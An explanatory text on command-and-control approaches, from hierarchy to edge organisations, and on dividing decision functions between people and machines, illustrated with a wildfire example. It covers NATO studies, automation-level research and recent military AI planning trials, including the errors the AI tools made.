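The forest service and the village brigade had several ways to avoid jamming the road. A county fire chief could have taken charge of both, each could have taken part of the district, they could have made a joint plan, or their crew leaders could have coordinated by radio. Different people would carry out the five functions under each arrangement.

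Each way of sharing out the functions is a different command and control (C2) approach. Alberts and Hayes compare C2 approaches along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction (including how well people can communicate) and the distribution of information.

A person, group or machine holds a decision right when others accept it as the authority on a given kind of choice. This authority can come from law or rank, but also from merit or force of personality, so the actual allocation of decision rights may differ from the official one. Alberts and Hayes want researchers to record the actual allocation.

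They draw the three dimensions as the axes of a cube, though they admit this is a distortion because the dimensions affect each other. Who holds the decision rights largely determines who talks to whom, which in turn affects who learns what. An organisation also tends to occupy a region of the cube instead of a point, because its supply staff, for example, may work quite differently from its intelligence staff.

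### From a strict hierarchy to the "edge"

A strict hierarchy lies near one corner of the cube. A few people at the top hold the decision rights, and information follows the chain of command. An edge organisation, as Alberts and Hayes call it, lies at the opposite corner. It is a fully networked group in which many people can make decisions, anyone can contact anyone, and information is open to whoever needs it.

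Mission command lies between them. A superior states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates, as Grant did with Sherman. This gives subordinates more decision rights but does not necessarily change who they interact with or how much information they receive. A crew leader may be free to choose how to fight a fire while still reporting only to the chief and knowing little about the other crews.

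| Function | Strict hierarchy | Mission command | Edge organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The chief sets the purpose, roles and rules in detail | The chief sets the purpose and limits; crew leaders organise their own crews | The crews settle a purpose and divide the work among themselves |
| Control | The chief changes the arrangements | Crew leaders change them within the limits | Crews that notice a problem rearrange the work |
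| Situation monitoring | Reports go up to the chief | Reports go up, but crew leaders also use what they see | Everyone posts reports where the others can find them |
| Sensemaking | The chief and staff interpret and decide | Crew leaders do much of it | Crews do it together or separately, as needed |
| Execution | Crews follow detailed orders | Crews use their own methods | Crews coordinate directly with each other |

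Alberts and Hayes found at least six successful twentieth-century military approaches that were far from both extremes. Some used mission-type orders, but none spread decision rights widely enough to count as an edge approach.

Spreading the functions widely requires the same training and trust as self-synchronisation. People also have to know the possible courses of action and when each one is suitable. Alberts and Hayes doubt that giving everyone an equal say in every decision would work for most military missions, except in very small, capable units such as special forces.

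### Command within command

Suppose the county chief tells the forest service to keep the fire off the village road until evening, using eight crews and no backfires. By giving this order, the chief exercises command and sets the conditions under which the service's duty officer must carry out all five functions again. The officer chooses which ridge to hold, assigns the crews, collects their reports, decides when to move them and adjusts the plan. Each crew leader then does the same on a smaller scale.

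Alberts and Hayes call C2 "fractal" because of this nesting. Limits set at one level apply to every level below it, so no crew leader may light a backfire, even if it seems sensible from the hillside.

Different levels can use different approaches. The chief might leave nearly everything to the duty officer, who then directs every crew by radio. This service would be decentralised at the chief's level but not at the duty officer's, so a description of a C2 approach has to specify the level. In practice, the groups also don't nest neatly, because one person can belong to several. A paramedic in a fire crew may answer to the crew leader about where to stand and to a hospital about where to send the injured.

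### NATO's five levels

A NATO research group, SAS-065, defined five maturity levels of command and control for coalitions in which no single member is in charge. *Description of Maturity Levels for NNEC C2*, a paper on the scheme, applies the levels to relations between organisations, so each member may still run its own affairs as strictly or loosely as it likes.

| Level | Decision rights | Interaction and information | The two fire services |
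|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | Each organisation keeps its own | None between organisations | Both send eight crews up the same road |
| De-conflicted | Each keeps its own but accepts a boundary | Enough to find and remove conflicts | One takes the forest, the other the village |
| Coordinated | Each keeps its own, within a partly shared intent | Frequent contact and much wider sharing | The brigade wets the roofs before the service lights a backfire |
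| Collaborative | The members let the group settle one intent and one plan | Almost continuous contact | They pool crews and engines under a joint plan |
| Edge | Spread as widely as possible | Continuous contact and open access | Crews from both services organise themselves as the fire moves |

Organisations need only identify their conflicts and agree on boundaries to move from conflicted to de-conflicted. Their combined results can then approach the sum of what each could achieve alone. But boundaries are slow to redraw and can become weak points, for instance if the fire runs along the line between the forest and the village. Coordination links the separate plans so that they reinforce each other, which may take more planning time. The three arrangements in the flood evacuation were roughly conflicted, de-conflicted and coordinated, and moved 26, 46 and 56 people an hour respectively.

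The largest change in decision rights comes with collaboration. Before that, each organisation accepts limits on its own choices. When it collaborates, it gives the group authority over the common plan and must trust the others, because it depends on them to carry out their parts. Edge C2 goes further by relying on self-synchronisation instead of a formal joint plan.

The early paper calls the fifth level "agile" and includes in it the ability to choose among all the other approaches. Later NATO reports call the approach "edge". This name is clearer because a group that can work only as an edge organisation cannot choose another approach.

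Even conflicted C2 can be useful, for example in the first hours after a tsunami, when helping whoever is nearest may be better than waiting for a meeting. The paper adds that the relief effort has to move to a higher level of C2 over time.

### Pooling clues in ELICIT

Researchers have compared hierarchies with edge groups in ELICIT, an online game in which players work out who will attack what, where and when in a fictional terrorist plot. Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, reported 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students, all of whom had military or government experience.

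The game has 17 players and 68 clues. Each player gets two clues at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, so nobody can solve the plot alone. Players can send clues to anyone or post them on shared screens, but they may not talk.

In the hierarchy, one leader oversaw four team leaders, each with three analysts. Each team worked on one of the four questions and could use only the screen for that question, while the overall leader could use all four. The edge groups had no ranks, and everyone could use every screen. In some sessions, players could also send each other cards with their current answers, but players in the hierarchy could send them only to their direct superior or subordinates.

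Leweling and Nissen scored speed as

T = (3896 − t) / 3896,

where t is the number of seconds a player took to answer and 3,896 is the longest time in any session. Accuracy also ran from 0 to 1. Higher scores are better for both.

| Average score | Edge | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, all sessions | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Speed, with cards | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Speed, without cards | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy, all sessions | 0.69 | 0.66 |

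Overall, the edge players answered about nine minutes sooner than those in the hierarchy, with no significant difference in accuracy. But in the sessions without cards, the two groups were equally fast.

It is hard to say why, because different people played each type of organisation in the sessions without cards. One group, mostly PhD students, always played as an edge organisation, and another, mostly students with special operations or intelligence backgrounds, always played as a hierarchy. The second group may have been quick regardless of how it was organised.

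The two groups with cards provide better evidence, since each played twice in each form, in opposite orders. The group that switched from edge to hierarchy became about 22 minutes slower, then recovered in its last session. The group that switched from hierarchy to edge became about 15 minutes faster, then improved by about as much again in the next session. Practice alone would not explain both changes.

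However, the scoring probably favoured the edge groups. It averaged all the players' answers, so an analyst who could open only the "who" screen still had to name the target, place and time. In a working hierarchy, only the leader might need to know the whole answer. The evidence is also weaker than 210 independent results would be, because the 210 answers analysed came from only 16 sessions and players in the same session influence each other.

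Leweling and Nissen acknowledge that the task was artificial and that none of the players was a working intelligence analyst. The plot never changes, which also makes the task less useful for studying changing environments. Nobody acts on the answer, and the experimenters assign the roles in advance. ELICIT therefore mainly tests how people circulate information and make sense of it, and reveals little about command, control or execution.

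Other experiments suggest that the best structure depends on the people and the problem. Powley and Nissen's *If You Can't Trust, Stick to Hierarchy*, which also used ELICIT data, found that hierarchies did much worse than flexible groups, but that the effect of structure depended strongly on trust. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, based on an experiment with 1,620 people, argues for a central core when a group has to search for new ideas. If everything passes through the core, people further out cannot influence each other directly and are less likely to mislead each other.

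### Agility and the best approach

Alberts and Hayes expected the right approach to depend on how fast the situation changes, how familiar it is, and how much of the necessary information people have. A familiar problem that changes slowly suits central planning. They left the question of which approach suits which situation to further research.

*C2 Agility*, a report by a later NATO group, SAS-085, defines agility as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. It measures agility as the proportion of possible missions and circumstances in which an organisation succeeds. Suppose a fire service faces ten kinds of emergency. It can handle five under central direction, which scores 0.5, and seven as an edge organisation, which scores 0.7. Both approaches work for four of the kinds, so although edge is more agile, one kind can be handled only under central direction.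 A service that can switch between the two approaches can handle eight kinds and scores 0.8.

The score depends heavily on which ten emergencies are on the list. If most are routine, central direction will look better. NATO recognised that such lists tend to omit rare disasters, and suggested also estimating agility from six components:

- responsiveness, or acting in time;
- versatility, or coping with different conditions without having to change;
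- flexibility, or having more than one way to succeed;
- resilience, or recovering from damage;
- adaptability, or changing one's own organisation and procedures;
- innovativeness, or finding new ways to do things.

SAS-085 mainly counted successes. It used four simulation platforms, one of them ELICIT, and eight case studies, including the Rwandan genocide, the 2007 cyber attack on Estonia, the 2010 Haiti earthquake and two Olympic Games. The group concluded that edge C2 is not always best and that organisations need to be able to change their approach. It also found that coalition members usually work in different ways and do not necessarily converge.

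The conclusion that no single approach suits every mission is plausible, and it contradicted an earlier impression that NATO was promoting edge C2 for everyone. But the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The simulated agility assessments used software agents instead of people, so the results depend on how the programmers expected people to behave. The group described its case studies as subjective and qualitative.

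The researchers were not independent of the theory either. NATO's *Executive Overview Task Group SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* names Alberts as chairman. He also co-wrote *International Multi-Experimentation Analysis on C2 Agility* (2013), which presented experiments on the hypothesis that more networked approaches are more agile. Leweling and Nissen took their hypotheses from Alberts and Hayes. This makes replication by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

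### From theory to practice

The next group, SAS-104, worked from 2014 to 2017 and added more cases in another NATO report with the main title *C2 Agility*. One was Operation Anaconda, an American battle in Afghanistan in March 2002. The land, air and special forces began with little shared information and too few aircraft. When the fighting proved heavier than expected, commanders on the ground received more authority and the forces coordinated more closely. The battle then went better, but more aircraft arrived at the same time, so the case cannot show how much the new approach contributed.

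NATO also found that records of past operations often lacked the details needed to tell which approach people had used. Researchers who already know the outcome then have to fill the gaps, and may be inclined to conclude that people used a suitable approach whenever an operation succeeded.

A study of a large forest fire in Sweden in 2014 illustrates why switching approaches is difficult. The conditions were so unusual that the organisations fighting the fire did not reach a suitable approach early on, and their common picture of the situation was missing or inadequate. SAS-104 concluded that organisations have to practise several approaches, and switching between them, before an operation begins.

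Few seem to have done so by 2017. SAS-104 reported that people understood the ideas better than before but that adoption lagged. Britain was trying out a five-level model for assessing headquarters, and the Netherlands was studying how an edge force might work. NATO's planning directive did not explicitly mention C2 agility, and planners considered which approach to use only if it occurred to them.

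## How functions can be divided between humans and machines

A fire service can also give some of the functions to machines. A computer could monitor the hills through cameras, predict how fast a fire will grow, or call out the crews. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which functions to give to people and which to machines.

Each such choice delegates decision rights. *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015), a presentation prepared for a US defence study, defines automation as delegating selected decision rights within specified rules, and autonomy as delegating them within command intent. For example, a computer that sends one crew for every 10 hectares reported is automated. If it is instead told to keep the fire off the village road and works out how many crews that takes, it is autonomous and has roughly the freedom of a crew leader under mission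 command.

### Comparing strengths

The oldest method is to ask whether people or machines do a job better. A 1951 report on the future of air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, included this list.

| People seemed better at | Machines of the time seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
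| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list assigns each function to either humans or machines, whichever perform it better. The computer would calculate how many crews a growing fire needs, and people would decide whether to protect the village or the plantation.

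The report itself was more cautious, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. Some entries are now out of date. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) acknowledges that machine learning routinely reasons inductively, which no machine could do in 1951. The paper defends the list as a theory that explains what people have chosen to automate, but does not recommend it as a design procedure. Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

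A deeper objection is that comparing people with machines means describing people in mechanical terms, and engineers can eventually build a machine to do anything they can describe exactly. The method would then gradually remove people from every job. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities, such as judgement, that nobody can describe mechanically. This reply is weaker now that machines can learn a task from examples without an exact description.

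Kott and Alberts also compare the strengths of people and machines, one function at a time. But they add that whoever holds a decision right must not only be competent but also be able to interact with the right people and get the necessary information. A computer with the best fire forecasts should therefore not direct the crews if it cannot reach them by radio. This improves on applying Fitts's list literally, which means assigning each job as if nobody else were involved.

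### Choosing a level for each stage

A machine can help with a job without taking it over. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. In a later, slightly simplified version, they are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
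5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

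When the fire chief is busy, crews at level 5 wait for an answer, while crews at level 6 leave unless the chief objects. People often say the human is "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages and gives each stage its own level of automation. A fire service could automate its forecasts almost completely and still have a person choose the response. Designers choose the levels by first considering the likely effects on people's workload and situation awareness, and whether people will trust the machine too much or lose skills. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

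| Stage | Closest function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Situation monitoring | A lookout telephones | The computer chooses where to point the cameras |
| Information analysis | Sensemaking (understanding and prediction) | The chief studies a map | The computer forecasts the size of the fire |
| Decision and action selection | Sensemaking (decision) | The computer lists options | The computer chooses how many crews to send |
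| Action implementation | Execution | A dispatcher telephones each crew | The computer calls out the crews |

In this model, control appears as another pass through the stages rather than a separate stage, because comparing the fire with the plan is a kind of analysis and sending more crews is a new decision. The model does not cover changes to roles and rules.

No stage corresponds to command either. The third stage covers decisions but not the choice of purpose, because the computer can rank its options only after somebody has said whether the village matters more than the plantation. The stages also describe a single task, so they do not settle how the forest service and the village brigade should divide the work. Choosing the levels is part of command, because it determines who decides what.

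### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to the people left to supervise an automatic industrial process. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but loses the practice needed to do so. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions.

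Suppose a dispatcher handles 300 fires a year. If a computer takes over the 290 routine ones, the dispatcher handles only ten a year, all of them difficult cases that don't fit the computer's rules. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) also points out that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, so taking over is slow.

De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts's report had already addressed the problem. It advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them, and it recommended giving people active tasks. This defends the report, but applying its list literally would still give the computer all 290 routine fires. The service could instead have the dispatcher handle one routine fire in ten. That would give the dispatcher 29 more fires a year, for a total of 39, or about three a month. However, the dispatcher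 would handle those 29 fires less efficiently than the computer.

### The evidence on degree of automation

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, measured this trade-off in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level at the same stage, or took over a later stage. (The researchers had no way to rank a system with much automation at an early stage against one with a little at a late stage, but none of the experiments required this.)

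The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (C − D) / n,

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated system did better, D the number in which it did worse, and n the number of pairs. With three systems there are three pairs. If more automation went with better performance in two of them and worse in one, τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The average results were as follows.

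| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people did worse when they suddenly had to work without it. The findings on workload and situation awareness were borderline statistically significant, and individual experiments gave conflicting results on both.

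The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, where τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weak support for it because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both.

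The values of τ also show only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34 per cent worse. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers related criticism by proposing both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model. A fire service would be wise to expect the trade-off and to measure its size by switching off the computer during exercises with its own dispatchers.

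### Designing for interdependence

Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected function allocation altogether in 2002. They argued that replacing a person with a machine always changes the job. When a computer takes over dispatching, somebody has to enter the crews' positions, judge whether the forecast is plausible and explain strange orders to crew leaders. These tasks are new, so a list of the old tasks cannot show who should do them. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how a machine can become a good "team player" instead of asking "who does what".

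Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it. The dispute is about what to do next. Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can give up function allocation, and Sheridan replied that researchers had yet to define cooperation with a machine in usable terms. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of teamwork are hard to test and offer no guidance on whether to automate a given function. These replies seem right, since somebody has to decide whether the computer or the dispatcher calls out the crews. But Dekker and Woods are also right that the decision is incomplete until it covers the new tasks that automation creates.

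Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed and described in detail in 2014, is a method for dividing functions between humans and machines. Designers list the tasks and ask which people or machines could perform each one, which could assist, and whether the assistance is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable. They use the answers to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

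The computer calculates the forecast of the fire's growth, but a crew leader on the ridge may notice first that the wind has turned. The leader has to be able to see which wind direction the forecast uses (observability), know that the computer will recalculate after a correction (predictability), and have a way to enter the correction (directability). The computer needs the crew's position, an estimate of when the crew will run out of water, and a way to request a wind reading. Allocating functions by stage would only assign the analysis to the computer, and might provide none of these connections.

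Johnson's team used the method to prepare for a simulated disaster-response contest for robots in 2013, and won. This shows that the method is practical, though we can't tell how much of the win was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill. Every connection also takes time to build and attention to use, so a crew leader fighting a fire may not want to answer a computer's questions about the wind.

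### Fixed and changing allocation

A division of functions between humans and machines that suits one small fire may not suit five large ones. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many disappointing results to designers fixing the type and level of automation in advance. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* holds that the right partnership between people and AI depends on how complex the task is, how quickly somebody has to decide, and how certain the information is, all of which can change during a fire.

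Suppose the computer produces 30 recommendations an hour and the chief needs three minutes to check each one. The chief can check 20 an hour, so ten are waiting after an hour, and the newest will wait half an hour. If the computer carried out minor recommendations itself whenever more than five were waiting, the chief could concentrate on the rest. When the backlog cleared, the chief would check everything again.

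It is difficult to decide who should be allowed to make the switch. If only the chief can, an overloaded chief has one more thing to do, and may not notice the overload. Alternatively, the machine could switch when it detects the need. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes ways to estimate an operator's mental workload from physiological signals and behaviour, and to use the estimate to trigger assistance. But a machine that can take over decisions based on its own measurements also decides who holds authority, and a wrong estimate could take a decision away from a chief who was coping well.

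Command can set limits beforehand by specifying which decisions may pass between the chief and the computer, under what conditions, and who can reverse the change. Switching within those limits is control, whether the chief or the computer does it. Each switch must also be unmistakable to both, because no crews will be sent if the chief thinks the computer is sending them while the computer is waiting for approval.

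Authority can also shift from people to a machine without anyone deliberately transferring it. Richard and colleagues describe an imagined AI system that continually proposes how to redeploy military units. The number of proposals depends on the system's speed, regardless of how many officers are available to check them. Officers approve more proposals as the system becomes more reliable, but also as approving becomes a habit, so a high approval rate could reflect either. Once they approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why officers reject proposals.

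### How choosing sources affects what people can decide

Richard and colleagues argue that letting a machine collect information is risky when it chooses which sources to consult, even if people still make every decision. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships. It identifies gaps in the picture and queries the radars, aircraft or allied networks most likely to fill them, but nobody else checks whether it has found the right gaps.

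Suppose the fire service's computer controls six cameras and points them wherever its forecast is least certain. The wind keeps changing at the village, so all six turn there. A second fire starts beside the plantation, where no camera is pointed. The chief can still send crews anywhere, but won't send any to this fire because it isn't on the screen. By controlling the cameras, the computer has in practice ruled out one of the chief's options, although it had no authority to do so.

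Richard and colleagues' claim that choosing sources "confers decision rights" is a little too strong under Alberts and Hayes's definition. The computer has a recognised right to point cameras, but it only influences where the crews go. Human staff have always had similar influence, because they decide which reports reach the commander. But a chief usually knows that a staff officer is selecting reports and can ask what the officer left out. A computer may gain the same influence just by being installed, without anyone in the organisation having decided to grant it.

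The remedy takes little effort if designers plan for it early enough. Command could require the cameras to check every sector at least once every 20 minutes, whatever the forecast. The screen could show when a camera last covered each area, so that the duty officer does not assume an area is safe just because the map shows nothing there. The officer could also be allowed to turn a camera.

In one scenario about control, a system reorders priorities across several levels of command as a campaign develops. It might do so because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new priorities could be the same in both cases. A commander who sees only the new priorities therefore cannot tell whether the system is exercising control or has changed the intent. The paper's scenarios are illustrations rather than experiments, so they show how authority could move but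 not how often it does.

### Allocating the wildfire

According to Richard and colleagues, a person who has the right to override a machine can exercise it only with an accurate idea of how the system works, awareness of the situation, authority, and time. They cite studies of people supervising remote vehicles in which the time available was one of the best predictors of a successful takeover, often better than experience. The following allocation for the wildfire therefore includes an invented but plausible time for each override, up to when new orders go out.

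| Function | Who performs it | Who may override | What the override needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The fire chief and the head of the village brigade set the purpose and limits | The county chief | What is at risk, which crews are free, the danger to them | 60 minutes |
| Situation monitoring | The computer points the cameras | The duty officer | When a camera last covered each area | 2 minutes |
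| Sensemaking | The computer forecasts the fire and decides how many crews to send | The fire chief | The forecast, its assumptions and any reports that contradict it | 40 minutes |
| Control | The duty officer compares progress with the plan and moves crews | The fire chief | The plan, the crews' positions and the reason for the change | 10 minutes |
| Execution | The computer calls out the crews, who fight the fire | Each crew leader, for that crew | What the leader can see | Under a minute |

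On paper, a person can correct the computer at every point. Whether the correction comes in time depends on the fire. The forest service and the brigade together have 16 crews, enough to contain 160 hectares. At noon the fire covers 40 hectares. The computer wrongly forecasts that the river will stop it, and sends nobody. The time left for an override is

W = d × log₂(K / A) − r,

where d is again the doubling time and r the crews' travel time, K is the largest area they can contain, and A is the present area. The fire has to double twice to reach 160 hectares, and the crews need an hour to get there.

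If the fire doubles every hour, W = 2 − 1 = 1 hour. The chief takes 10 minutes to notice that no crews have left, 15 to find out why, 5 to decide and 10 to call them out. The crews leave at 12:40 and arrive at 1:40, when the fire covers about 127 hectares and 13 crews can contain it.

If the fire doubles every 45 minutes, W = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 hours. The same override takes 40 minutes, and at 1:40 the fire covers about 187 hectares, which would take 19 crews. The chief had the authority and the information and made the right decision, but the allocation failed because the override took longer than W. If the fire doubles every half-hour, W is zero, and no override would be fast enough.

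The service could shorten the override, for example by having the computer sound an alarm whenever it decides to send nobody to a fire near the village. It could station crews half an hour closer, which would add half an hour to W. Or it could send all crews to any fire of more than 20 hectares near the village, whatever the forecast, and let the chief turn them back. The crews would then leave at noon, while the chief was still thinking, and arrive at one o'clock, when even a fire that doubles every half-hour would have only just reached 160 hectares. If the forecast about the river was right, the service would have wasted some fuel and left its stations empty for a while.

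That rule works because crews can turn back. Nobody can undo a backfire once it is lit, so the computer should have to wait for the chief's approval before ordering one. A fire may move too fast for the chief to respond in time, so those in command have to decide before any fire starts whether the computer may order a backfire in that case.

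## What trials of machines have found, function by function

Whether a fire service should let a computer decide how many crews to send depends partly on how well computers make such decisions. In 2017 Kott and Alberts predicted which headquarters tasks machines would do well and which they would do badly. They thought that within a decade people would have to work with growing numbers of "intelligent things," and most of that decade has passed.

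### The forecast

Kott and Alberts expected machines to keep to formally stated goals, without agendas of their own, and to detect conflicts between goals. But people would find it "infuriating" to state their intent as precisely as a machine needs. They thought machines would also be good at control, because machines would recalculate quickly when a plan broke down and would overturn earlier decisions more readily than people do. In sensemaking, machines would sift large volumes of data, detect conflicting reports and search many options without bias, though they might miss a clever deception or an unconventional solution.

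Kott and Alberts expected much less of machines in dealing with people. They thought machines would negotiate badly, struggle to earn trust, miss unstated preferences and have difficulty explaining their conclusions. These weaknesses would handicap machines in command, which requires participants to agree on roles, and in execution, which requires them to coordinate. Kott and Alberts thought machines would negotiate better with each other than with people.

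The forecast assumed that machines would rely largely on models and algorithms supplied in advance. Many staff tools now use language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text. These models handle vague instructions much better but make different mistakes.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has compared planning software with its own staff in a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force divides C2 into 52 kinds of choice, according to DefenseScoop, and each trial covers one small part of the process. The work is mostly sensemaking, since it consists of finding and assessing options. Air Force officials reported these results for 2025:

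| Trial | Task | Staff without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Find ways to deal with battlefield problems, such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | The baseline | Staff using them worked seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, with errors about as common as in human work |
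| DASH 3, September | Produce complete courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of options usable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's options usable |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that in the first trial, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice.

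In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need about five hours to check one tool's solutions to a single problem.

The checking matters because some of the options would not have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that led the trial, described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were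 valid, although a single software correction would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 options would be unusable, and many would look much like the good ones.

The third trial found a large difference in quality. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that seven teams built tools. The 97 per cent is the best tool's result, while the 48 per cent describes the human options in general. Comparing the best tool with the best group of people, or the average tool with the average group, would be fairer.

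Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, mentioned other limitations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but the problems they were given included a drifting warship and an unexplained electromagnetic signal. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and one hour to solve the problems, under deliberate pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could use them. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use, and noted that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that people can execute.

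In May 2026 an Air Force trial called MASH linked three steps: identifying what could be done about a target, choosing the means and building a course of action around them. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a battle manager whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund described the first trends in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Accuracy matters more when steps are linked, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

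### An army brigade's exercise

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI in all its staff sections during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, did not use it to develop courses of action. Language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", he explained in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

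The brigade's task differed from those in DASH, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The DASH tools could work from tables of missiles, jammers and probabilities, whereas the brigade had to fit a defence to a particular piece of ground. The brigade also never let AI attempt this step, so the exercise cannot show that AI would have failed. Three of the brigade's staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, call AI's minor role in this step their most important finding, but they chose that role in advance.

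The brigade used AI to write orders. Twelve hours into planning, an officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later the staff had a draft order in the Army's format. The brigade completed three full orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers consider much faster than most brigades manage. Bell reports that the battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early, which left them time to rehearse. No similar brigade did the same exercise without AI, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the tools.

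The AI output contained wrong unit names, invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors but may have missed others. The tools also ran on a reliable, unclassified network that no enemy was trying to disrupt.

The exercise also provides some evidence on situation monitoring. The brigade received more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds, and used AI to process all of them. This supports the prediction that machines would cope with large volumes of data. But Bell does not say how many important reports the software missed or misread, and a headquarters that relies on the same software for its picture of the battle has little chance of noticing such errors.

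### What machines leave out

Kott and Alberts expected machines to be exhaustive. One test of this is mission analysis, in which a staff reads its orders and the available intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for briefs of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts had written 1,257 items for grading the briefs, including points to cover and mistakes to avoid.

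The score is

S = (R − M) / T,

where R is the total weight of the required points in the brief, M the weight of the listed mistakes it makes, and T the weight of all the required points. Suppose a brief about a wildfire should include the escape route (weight 9), the wind forecast (5) and a pond that could supply water (2). A brief that omits only the pond scores 14/16 = 0.88. If it also treats a rumour as confirmed, a mistake with a weight of 5, it scores 9/16 = 0.56.

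The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.57. The models included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those they had to piece together from several facts, and 33 per cent of those they had to infer. About six in ten failures were omissions. The models were good at listing constraints (72 per cent) but poor at working out what the commander still needed to know (31 per cent). They also made the listed mistakes about a quarter of the time.

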